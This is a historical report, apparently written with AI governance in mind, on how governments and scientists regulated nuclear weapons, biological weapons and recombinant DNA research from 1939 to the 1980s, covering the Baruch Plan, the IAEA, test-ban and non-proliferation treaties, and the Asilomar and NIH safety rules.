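This was self-regulation, in which a profession sets and enforces rules for its own members. Breit set up his scheme within weeks, about sixteen months after Szilard first wrote to Joliot. It closely resembled the one the French had turned down, but the main change since then was that France was falling to the German army.

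Katja Grace assessed Szilard's achievement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI and summarised her conclusions in *New report* (2015). She credits him with several correct predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and that atomic bombs could matter in the war with Germany. She is less impressed by the results of his actions. The patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. The uranium committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American bomb programme. His secrecy campaign led physicists to withhold many sensitive results. This could probably have been expected to slow the German project, but Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons, so it may not have made much difference.

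Grace also concludes that the secrecy effort largely ended with Joliot's refusal. That seems too early, since the carbon measurement and Turner's paper both date from 1940. Even so, Weart claims only that publishing the carbon figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. American secrecy about the figure mattered only because the Germans had made a mistake that publication would have exposed.

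### A state monopoly within a year

The US government built the bomb through the army's Manhattan Project, so when the bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 there was no private atomic industry to regulate. Officials already had draft legislation. On 3 October President Harry Truman called for quick passage of the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a commission of military and civilian experts control over all atomic energy. Anyone who breached its secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison and a fine. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, gives the fine as $100,000, while the American Physical Society (APS) gives it as $10,000.

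The project's scientists disagreed about the bill. Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, found it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Many scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories saw it as a way to keep research under the army in peacetime. They ran a publicity campaign and lobbied extensively in Washington. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Chicago group also recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, who argued that the government should not decide by statute how scientists could best do research. Their opposition slowed the bill, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg delayed it in the Senate with a parliamentary manoeuvre.

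Truman withdrew his support as the bill lost ground. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new special committee on atomic energy, introduced a substitute on 20 December 1945. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak and wanted soldiers, not civilians, to hold the weapons. Truman wrote to McMahon urging Congress to act "with utmost speed". According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July. Truman signed it on 1 August, 360 days after the bombing of Hiroshima, and civilians took over the atomic program from the army on 1 January 1947.

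The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of:

- all fissionable material in the country, including plutonium and enriched uranium, with compensation for any private owner;
- all plants that produced such material, apart from research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time;
- the bombs, laboratories, patents and technical information that the government already held.

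Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell or move it once it was out of the ground. The Act abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. Building or running a device powered by atomic energy required a licence, except for research or medical use. The Commission could not license any new kind of commercial use until it had reported on the likely effects and Congress had then been in session for ninety days. Applicants then had to be equipped to meet the Commission's safety standards.

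These licensing rules resembled safety-first governance, because the activity was illegal until the applicant satisfied the regulator. But Congress was more worried about foreign governments and spies than about accidents. The Act treated all information about making weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power as "restricted data" unless the Commission released it. Anyone who disclosed such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Scientists had objected to the ten-year sentences in the May-Johnson bill, but their campaign won only civilian control, not lighter punishment.

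Congress could move this quickly partly because the Act took little away from anyone. No company owned a reactor, and the new Commission took over a monopoly that the army already held. The main dispute was between soldiers and civilians inside the government, and the civilians' victory did not fully last. The Act let the President order the Commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. From the Eisenhower administration onward, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the military obtained custody of nearly every weapon in the stockpile, although it still needed presidential authority to use them.

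### Rival plans for international control

No American law could stop other countries from building a bomb. In 1944 Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating, because he thought only international control could prevent an arms race. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control, and in December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

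The Americans now needed a proposal. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, which gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its leading physicist. They started on 23 January and finished 52 days later. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, recall that they at first expected only to list alternatives, but agreed on the essentials of a plan within about a month. Their report became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

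The consultants concluded that inspection alone would not work. If governments ran their own uranium plants and merely promised not to make bombs, an international police force would have little chance of holding them to that promise. They proposed that a UN Atomic Development Authority own and operate every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that produced bomb material. Countries could still run safe operations, such as power stations using fuel from the Authority. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would start far ahead of the others if the system collapsed.

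The United States would reveal its knowledge in stages. Negotiators would first need enough information to judge whether the plan could work. Acheson's committee estimated that this information might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb within five years. The Authority would receive most of the remaining science when it was founded, industrial know-how when it took over production, and the design of the bomb last. The committee stressed that the plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

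The plan also had a technical flaw. The Authority was to supply power stations with fuel that had been "denatured" so that nobody could use it in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing fuel in this way is not possible, though people believed at the time that it was. According to the US State Department, readers questioned the idea after the report became public on 28 March, and Groves convened a group of Manhattan Project scientists to examine it.

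Bernard Baruch, a financier and Truman's representative on the UN commission, presented a revised plan on 14 June 1946. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a counter-proposal five days later.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The Authority owns and runs them | Private industry runs them under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
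| Violations | Balance of plants among countries limits the damage | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly by atomic attack | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not addressed | No veto on atomic matters | Veto stays |
| American bombs | Handed over in stages, with no fixed date | Given up in stages, each after a further step in control | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking force |

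The veto, which let any of the Security Council's five permanent members block its actions, became the main subject of public dispute. The Spectator (1946) quoted Baruch's demand for "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would be the threat of war, whatever the Council's voting rules.

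The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would disclose secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could abandon the process partway through while losing little. The Soviet plan put the risk on the United States instead, by requiring it to destroy its arsenal almost immediately, with only weak means of verifying that other countries were keeping the agreement.

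Neither side changed its position in the following months. The UN commission approved Baruch's plan on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and a control system without the Soviet Union was pointless. Arguments continued until 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, an online essay on the episode's lessons for AI. The much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

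Both countries kept working on bombs throughout the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, about a year later than Bush and Conant had thought a rival could catch up. The test still surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The number of atomic bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, and the two countries had over 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

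### Why the negotiations failed

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that radical proposals had an unusual opening in late 1945 and early 1946. People expected any future major war to destroy whole cities, the last war had discredited ordinary diplomacy, and governments were already founding new international bodies. The scientists who had built the bomb also campaigned for international control. Even Byrnes, who had hoped to use the bomb as leverage in talks with the Soviets, came to favor cooperation when he found that it was not helping.

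This support was shallow, and events soon weakened it. In February and March 1946, while Lilienthal's group was writing, the exposure of a Soviet spy ring alarmed the West, Soviet troops overstayed a deadline to leave Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. They judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes was enough to produce it. They also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

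Domestic secrecy made the problem worse. Seven weeks after Baruch's speech, Truman signed a law that barred exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan required the United States to share some of its knowledge before those safeguards were in place. An approved treaty would have overridden the ban, but negotiators had to reach one while the ban was in force.

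Another explanation is that Stalin would never have agreed to any workable plan. Documents collected by the University of Maryland Digital Archive show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable. Historians generally think that the Soviet government put forward Gromyko's plan for propaganda and expected the Americans to reject it. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have put an international body in charge of Soviet uranium mines, and Baruch's would have opened Soviet resources to a survey at the start. Both would have let the United States keep its bombs until a later stage. Stalin had sped up his own bomb project after Hiroshima and could have a bomb within a few years, so he probably had little reason to accept either plan.

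Critics of American policy reply that the United States never made an offer the Soviets could reasonably accept. They argue that Baruch's plan locked in an American advantage, and Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock, who calls it an "obvious propaganda ploy". The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a later study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the plan an early and serious attempt at control. The sequence of disclosures supports the critics whatever Baruch intended, though the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had also let Washington decide when the United States would disarm.

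The State Department's plan of December 1945 was more flexible. It allowed the parties to begin one stage before completing the previous one, so neither would have had to finish its concessions before the other started. Byrnes presented the plan in Moscow at the conference where Stalin accepted the UN commission. His acceptance is only weak evidence that he would have accepted more, because a commission to study the problem required him to give up almost nothing.

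## Treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, 1953 to 1975

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments gave up on putting all dangerous nuclear work under a single international owner and negotiated narrower agreements, four of which took effect between 1957 and 1975. Negotiators argued mostly about verification, meaning how one party checks that another is complying, and they often moved faster by making inspections optional or leaving them out.

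| Agreement | Clock starts | Time to signature | Signature to entry into force | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | 34 months | 9 months | Only where a state takes the Agency's help or asks for them |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | 9 months | 2 months | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal, about 1958 | About 10 years | 20 months | On nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons |
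| Biological Weapons Convention | Nixon's renunciation, November 1969 | 28 months | Almost 3 years | None |

The starting points for these timings are debatable. No accident led to the first or last of these agreements, so each is measured from a president's announcement. The test ban came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, but more than nine years after the explosion that made fallout a public issue.

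### The International Atomic Energy Agency

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their bomb material to an international agency, which would supply it for peaceful uses. The Soviet Union objected in January 1954 that peaceful reactors could also produce material for bombs, so spreading them might intensify the arms race. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the Americans went ahead without the Soviets. Britain produced a first draft of the statute in December 1954, and a group of eight Western states and uranium producers worked on it in 1955. The group planned to found the agency first, then invite everyone else. David Fischer helped negotiate the statute and then worked for the Agency for more than twenty years, so he is well informed but not neutral.

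The Soviet Union joined the talks on the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in July 1955. Fischer thinks this would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years. Twelve states, now including India and Brazil, settled most of the text in eight weeks in early 1956. A conference of 81 states approved the statute on 23 October, and it took effect on 29 July 1957. In *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Bechhoefer (1959) considered the success of the negotiations the most significant thing about them.

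By 1956 American officials shared some of the Soviet worry. Promoting atomic energy abroad made it harder to control, and nobody knew whether inspections would work. An official at the US Atomic Energy Commission asked whether the United States should abandon the plan, and concluded that doing so would only leave the market to suppliers who worried less about weapons.

States could join the Agency easily because its statute required little of them. A member had to pay its share of the costs but did not have to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards applied only if a state took the Agency's help or asked for them, and inspectors then had a right of access "at all times to all places and data". The Agency would report violations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union kept the veto that Baruch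 had wanted to remove. India still opposed strong safeguards. Its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, complained that they would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the countries that received help.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich concludes from this history that states adopted the instruments they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones. She adds that Eisenhower's proposal was also meant to divert public attention from the military uses of atomic energy to the peaceful ones.

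The store of bomb material was never created, partly because many members of Congress preferred to supply countries directly and choose who received the material. Inspections started slowly. In January 1961 the Agency's board approved its first safeguards rules, which covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat. Inspectors normally had to give a week's notice, and a state could reject any inspector. The first inspection, of a small research reactor in Norway, took place in 1962, more than eight years after Eisenhower's speech.

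### Fallout and the first test ban talks

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died. India called for an immediate end to all nuclear explosions. The United States deflected the call by proposing a UN scientific committee on the effects of radiation.

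The Soviet Union proposed a test ban in May 1955, but as part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases. In *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, Kimball and Boese regard most superpower proposals of those years as propaganda. Eisenhower endorsed a ban in 1957, on condition that both sides also stopped producing bomb material and accepted inspections, which the Soviet government was certain to refuse.

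The first halt to testing came without a treaty. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union declared that it would stop testing if others did. That summer, experts from several countries met for two months and concluded that a network of monitoring stations, with inspections if needed, could police a complete ban. Eisenhower offered to negotiate and to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then held no full-scale tests for nearly three years, though France exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

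This moratorium reduced fallout only until it ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere. The United States resumed underground tests that month and atmospheric tests the following April. In 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

### Deadlock over inspections

Nuclear explosions in the air release radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. American negotiators therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government thought the inspectors would be spies. American weapons scientists and military leaders feared that the Soviets would cheat. Robert McNamara, President John F. Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled one claim that the Soviets could test bombs behind the moon.

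The United States and the Soviet Union spent years bargaining over the number of inspections. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in 1960 the United States suggested 20 and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 the Soviets withdrew their offer, and in January 1962 they walked out of the three-power talks in Geneva after 353 meetings. By February 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections, and the Soviets were again willing to consider two or three.

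In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed banning tests only in the atmosphere. This would have avoided the problem, because such a ban needed no inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed atmospheric testing, said it would accept only a complete ban.

### Ten days in Moscow

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war and made President Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, keener to reduce tensions. They began writing to each other privately about a ban on nuclear tests, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In the spring of 1963 Khrushchev accepted an American and British proposal to send senior envoys to Moscow. On 10 June Kennedy announced the meeting and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. On 2 July Khrushchev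 said he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests.

Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, had instructions to seek the most comprehensive test ban possible. At the first meeting, on 15 July, Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection. He compared American assurances about spying to a cat promising to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. Harriman reported that there was "obviously no use arguing point", according to the *Editorial Note* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. He and his British colleague agreed to negotiate a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

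The negotiators finished on 25 July, ten days after they started. Ministers signed the treaty on 5 August, the US Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October. Harriman thought Khrushchev's main motive was his quarrel with China. If most other countries joined, China would stand out for refusing to stop polluting the air.

The talks were so short partly because they followed nearly a decade of deliberation, according to ADST's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), which is based on interviews with American diplomats. Such long preparation seems to be common. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) studied ten treaties and interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts. He found that governments usually prepare arms control treaties for years or decades and then wait for a political opening. However, he chose the treaties partly because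 they had worked well, so his study cannot show how often such preparation fails.

Leaving out underground tests settled the verification dispute and made the treaty acceptable to the American military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff grudgingly supported it after Kennedy promised an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Underground testing then increased, according to EBSCO, and continued for three decades. Governments did not complete a treaty against all tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

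Even so, the treaty achieved its main aim. Atmospheric fallout fell sharply, although two countries that never signed kept testing above ground, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Kimball and Boese argue that this success reduced public pressure for a complete ban, because it removed the part of the arms race that people could see and most disliked. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, agrees that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race, but thinks it helped slow the spread of weapons to other countries because underground tests cost much more. The treaty did not stop China from exploding its first bomb in October 1964.

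### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland had formally proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons around 1958. The French and Chinese bombs made that spread a more urgent problem, and the IAEA's safeguards were not designed to prevent it. Those safeguards mostly covered single plants or shipments of fuel, so a country could accept inspectors at one reactor and build another without inspection.

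The Soviet Union also did not support safeguards until June 1963, a month before the Moscow talks. Its representative then voted to extend them to large reactors and told a startled board that his country had always considered safeguards the Agency's most important task. Fischer attributes the reversal mainly to fear of West Germany's growing nuclear industry. Over the next five years, the Agency extended its rules to fuel plants too.

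The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970. The five states that had already exploded nuclear weapons could keep them, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Other members agreed not to build any nuclear explosive and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The treaty did not require inspections in the five nuclear-armed states, which made it easier for them to support strict checks on everyone else.

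The new safeguards took only nine months to work out. Representatives of 48 states met from June 1970 to March 1971 and agreed on a model agreement of 116 paragraphs. They had a deadline, because the treaty gave its first members 180 days to start negotiating their own safeguards agreements and another 18 months to finish. The United States and the Soviet Union both pushed for strong inspection powers.

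West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries would have to accept inspections, and they won limits on them. In routine inspections, inspectors could check only nuclear material that the state had declared, and only at agreed "strategic points" inside each plant. The Agency had to ask for the state's consent to carry out a "special inspection" elsewhere. If the state refused, its board could demand access and report continued refusal to the Security Council.

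Members of Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, still delayed joining the treaty. They wanted Euratom to do the inspections and the IAEA to make only spot checks. The IAEA refused, and the two bodies eventually agreed to work in parallel. West Germany and four of its partners ratified the treaty in May 1975, but their safeguards agreement took effect only in February 1977. Japan's followed that December. Inspections therefore began in some of the most important countries more than seven years after the treaty took effect.

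Latin American governments agreed on a treaty with compulsory inspections sooner. Alarmed by the Cuban missile crisis, they opened the Treaty of Tlatelolco for signature in February 1967, less than five years after the crisis. It banned nuclear weapons from the region and required IAEA safeguards on all its members' nuclear activities. Most of these countries had little nuclear industry to inspect. Argentina and Brazil, which had the most, maintained until the late 1980s that the treaty allowed them to build "peaceful" nuclear explosives.

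### The ban on biological weapons

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons, according to Tucker and Mahan's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009). The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production, and the United States had not ratified it. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons before chemical weapons.

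The American government reviewed its policy in 1969, amid public controversy over both kinds of weapon. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists documents that date the order for the review to 28 May and the decision to 25 November. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons unconditionally and limited the American programme to defensive research. A further decision in 1970 covered toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce. Nixon could act within six months because his advisers considered the weapons unnecessary and he did not need another government's agreement.

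In a statement held in the Meselson Archive, Nixon also backed the principles of a British draft treaty, but wanted to add "necessary safeguards". He did not make American disarmament depend on these safeguards. In the same statement, reproduced in Dilemma X's *Remembering yesteryear* (2013), he assured Americans that their intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons and required members to destroy any they had. It created no inspection body. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

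The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly under cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia finally acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the convention. An encyclopedia article, *Biological Weapons Convention*, dates the programme from the 1920s to at least 1992, which includes about seventeen years when the convention was in force.

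Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the test ban had inspectors, but governments could detect atmospheric tests from abroad. Germ weapons plants are harder to detect because they can be small and look much like vaccine factories, and Western intelligence agencies did not discover the scale of the Soviet program in time to stop it. A treaty without inspectors is therefore much riskier when violations are easy to hide.

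Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add inspections to it. In July 2001, after seven years of talks, the United States withdrew its support, arguing that inspectors could expose companies' trade secrets and endanger national security, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Biological weapons protocol talks unresolved*. Khrushchev had made a similar security argument in 1963. Britain had suggested leaving chemical weapons for later, and a treaty that covered them and included inspections did not open for signature until 1993.

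### Iraq and the slow growth of nuclear inspections

Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet Union. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha nuclear centre twice a year. But the centre had more than 80 buildings that they could not enter on a routine visit, and some of these housed parts of a secret weapons programme. The IAEA found out what Iraq had been doing only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave it much wider powers and the United States told it where to look.

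The Agency had applied the 1971 rules correctly and found no significant diversion of the material Iraq had declared, but those rules did not let routine inspectors check whether the declaration was complete. The right to a special inspection might have helped, but the Agency had never used it at an undeclared site, and without intelligence it would not have known where to inspect.

That right soon proved hard to enforce in North Korea. Laboratory analysis of samples indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and satellite images pointed to two hidden waste stores. The Agency asked for a special inspection, and North Korea refused. In 1994 the United States agreed to a deal that stopped North Korea from separating more plutonium, but the deal put off inspection of the two sites for at least five years.

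The IAEA's board declared Iraq in violation of its safeguards agreement in July 1991. In December 1993 the board endorsed a programme to strengthen safeguards, and in June 1995 it approved the measures that needed no new legal powers. The rest required a new agreement, the Additional Protocol. Some European governments objected that the proposals were intrusive and might expose commercial secrets, and the drafting committee met 55 times. The board approved the protocol on 15 May 1997, almost six years after the finding against Iraq. Governments had acted faster after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, adopting two conventions on nuclear accidents within months, but those dealt with warnings and assistance and did not require states to admit inspectors.

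The Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to every building on a nuclear site, and to factories that make parts for uranium enrichment plants even if they hold no nuclear material. It applies only in states that choose to adopt it. At the end of 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol in force, and 47 had only the agreement, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Russia supports universal adoption but opposes making it compulsory, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website.

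## Genetic engineering, 1973 to 1986

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop doing certain experiments with genes. Nobody had fallen ill, and no government had told them to act. Scientists largely complied, whereas Leo Szilard had failed to get a comparable pact among nuclear physicists in 1939. Within two years of the request, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, had issued detailed safety rules. But the rules bound only federally funded researchers, Congress never turned them into law, and by 1981 NIH had exempted most experiments from them.

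### Gene splicing and its feared hazards

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. They cut the pieces with restriction enzymes, bacterial proteins that cut DNA at specific points. In 1972 researchers found that one of these enzymes, EcoRI, left "sticky" ends that would attach to any DNA cut with the same enzyme. A researcher could therefore splice a gene from a toad or a virus into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and can pass to one another. When a bacterium took up the plasmid and multiplied, it copied the foreign gene too. Herbert Boyer in San Francisco and Stanley Cohen at Stanford soon used the method to combine resistance to two antibiotics in a single plasmid, which they put into the bacterium *E. coli*.

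*E. coli* was convenient because laboratories had studied it for decades, but it also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Biologists feared that an altered strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance, produce a toxin or carry genes from a cancer-causing virus into people. They had no good way to estimate how likely any of this was.

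The first warning predated EcoRI. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces it to June 1971, when the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg at Stanford. Berg planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Pollack later compared the state of the field to a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step in the autumn of 1971.

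SV40 was a worrying choice because it had contaminated early polio vaccine given to several million people. At a meeting in January 1973, experts reported no sign that the recipients' cancer rates had changed, though they would need a fuller study to be sure.

### The Berg letter

In June 1973 Boyer described the new splicing work at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an annual scientific meeting in New Hampshire. Two researchers then asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to schedule a discussion of the dangers. The participants still there on the last morning took about half an hour to decide, by vote, to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. In a letter published in *Science* that September, Singer and Söll asked for a committee and possibly guidelines, but not for a halt.

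The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. He met six colleagues for one day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. Berg recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. Four more scientists, including Boyer and Cohen, joined them in signing the letter that appeared in *Science* on 26 July. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment:

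- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where such bacteria did not already have it;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that could copy itself.

They also urged caution in splicing animal DNA into bacteria, asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would have to wait.

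Many scientists protested. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, thought the letter was pompous, and a word missing from the version in *Nature* made it seem to ban his long-standing research. But Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions and promised to stop his own experiments of the first kind. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. The letter included no means of checking compliance, so that claim depends on the absence of known violations.

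Berg's group had several advantages over Szilard. They had the Academy's endorsement, and the scientists who had developed the technique signed the letter. They asked people to give up only some experiments, for what looked like a few months.

### Asilomar

The international meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg had the final say on the invitations, which went to about 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended.

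The first three days were disorderly. A panel on animal viruses arrived without realising its report was due, and wrote a draft the night before the opening. A panel on plasmids proposed a long list of restrictions. When Anderson asked which of its members had handled bacteria that cause epidemics, they admitted that they probably had too little experience. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without such restrictions.

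Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, made agreement easier by promoting the use of bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. Researchers called this biological containment, as opposed to physical containment with filters, sealed rooms and safety cabinets. On the third evening, lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over their experiments. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show they could finish the job themselves.

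The organisers spent that night writing a statement. The next morning the participants agreed by an overwhelming majority that work should resume with safeguards, then argued over the details until lunch. Berg called a vote on the whole statement, and only four or five people opposed it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen said he could not support a text without seeing its wording. On 28 February, the day after the conference ended, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, seven months after the Berg letter.

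In the final version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed that precautions should match the estimated risk. They set out four levels:

| Risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and probably slight | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no food or smoking |
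| Low | New combinations that should not make the host much more dangerous | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Could produce a significant disease agent or disrupt an ecosystem | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened hosts |
| High | Could cause severe harm to people or ecosystems | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened hosts |

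They considered some experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory. These included cloning DNA from highly infectious organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product. They also wanted safety precautions to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved.

### The NIH guidelines

According to Singer's 1976 account, NIH's advisory committee spent about a year and a half turning these principles into a rulebook. Donald Fredrickson, by then NIH director, issued it on 23 June 1976. The new rules were stricter than the Asilomar statement they replaced, according to an abstract of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

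*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes how the guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. Physical levels ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed facility for dangerous pathogens. Biological levels depended on how poorly the host and its plasmid or virus could survive outside the laboratory. Some weakened bacteria, for example, could not live in natural environments, and some plasmids could not move to other bacteria. The guidelines also prohibited certain experiments, including the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment.

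Each institution had to set up a biohazards committee to oversee its own researchers. In January 1980 NIH began letting many scientists report their experiments only to this committee, instead of also sending the details to NIH.

The National Institutes of Health (1976) announced that the rules took effect immediately at its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, while other laboratories were only "expected" to adopt them. The penalty for breaking the rules was loss of funding. Other federal agencies that funded such research later applied the same conditions. For federally funded scientists, the system resembled safety-first governance, because they had to meet the containment standard before starting an experiment and some experiments were prohibited.

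Companies using their own money did not have to follow the NIH guidelines. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, reports that most complied voluntarily. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* claims instead that the FDA and other agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. Johnson's account is more convincing, because in 1980 a senator was still proposing a law that would only have required companies to tell the government what they were doing, and Congress did not act on it.

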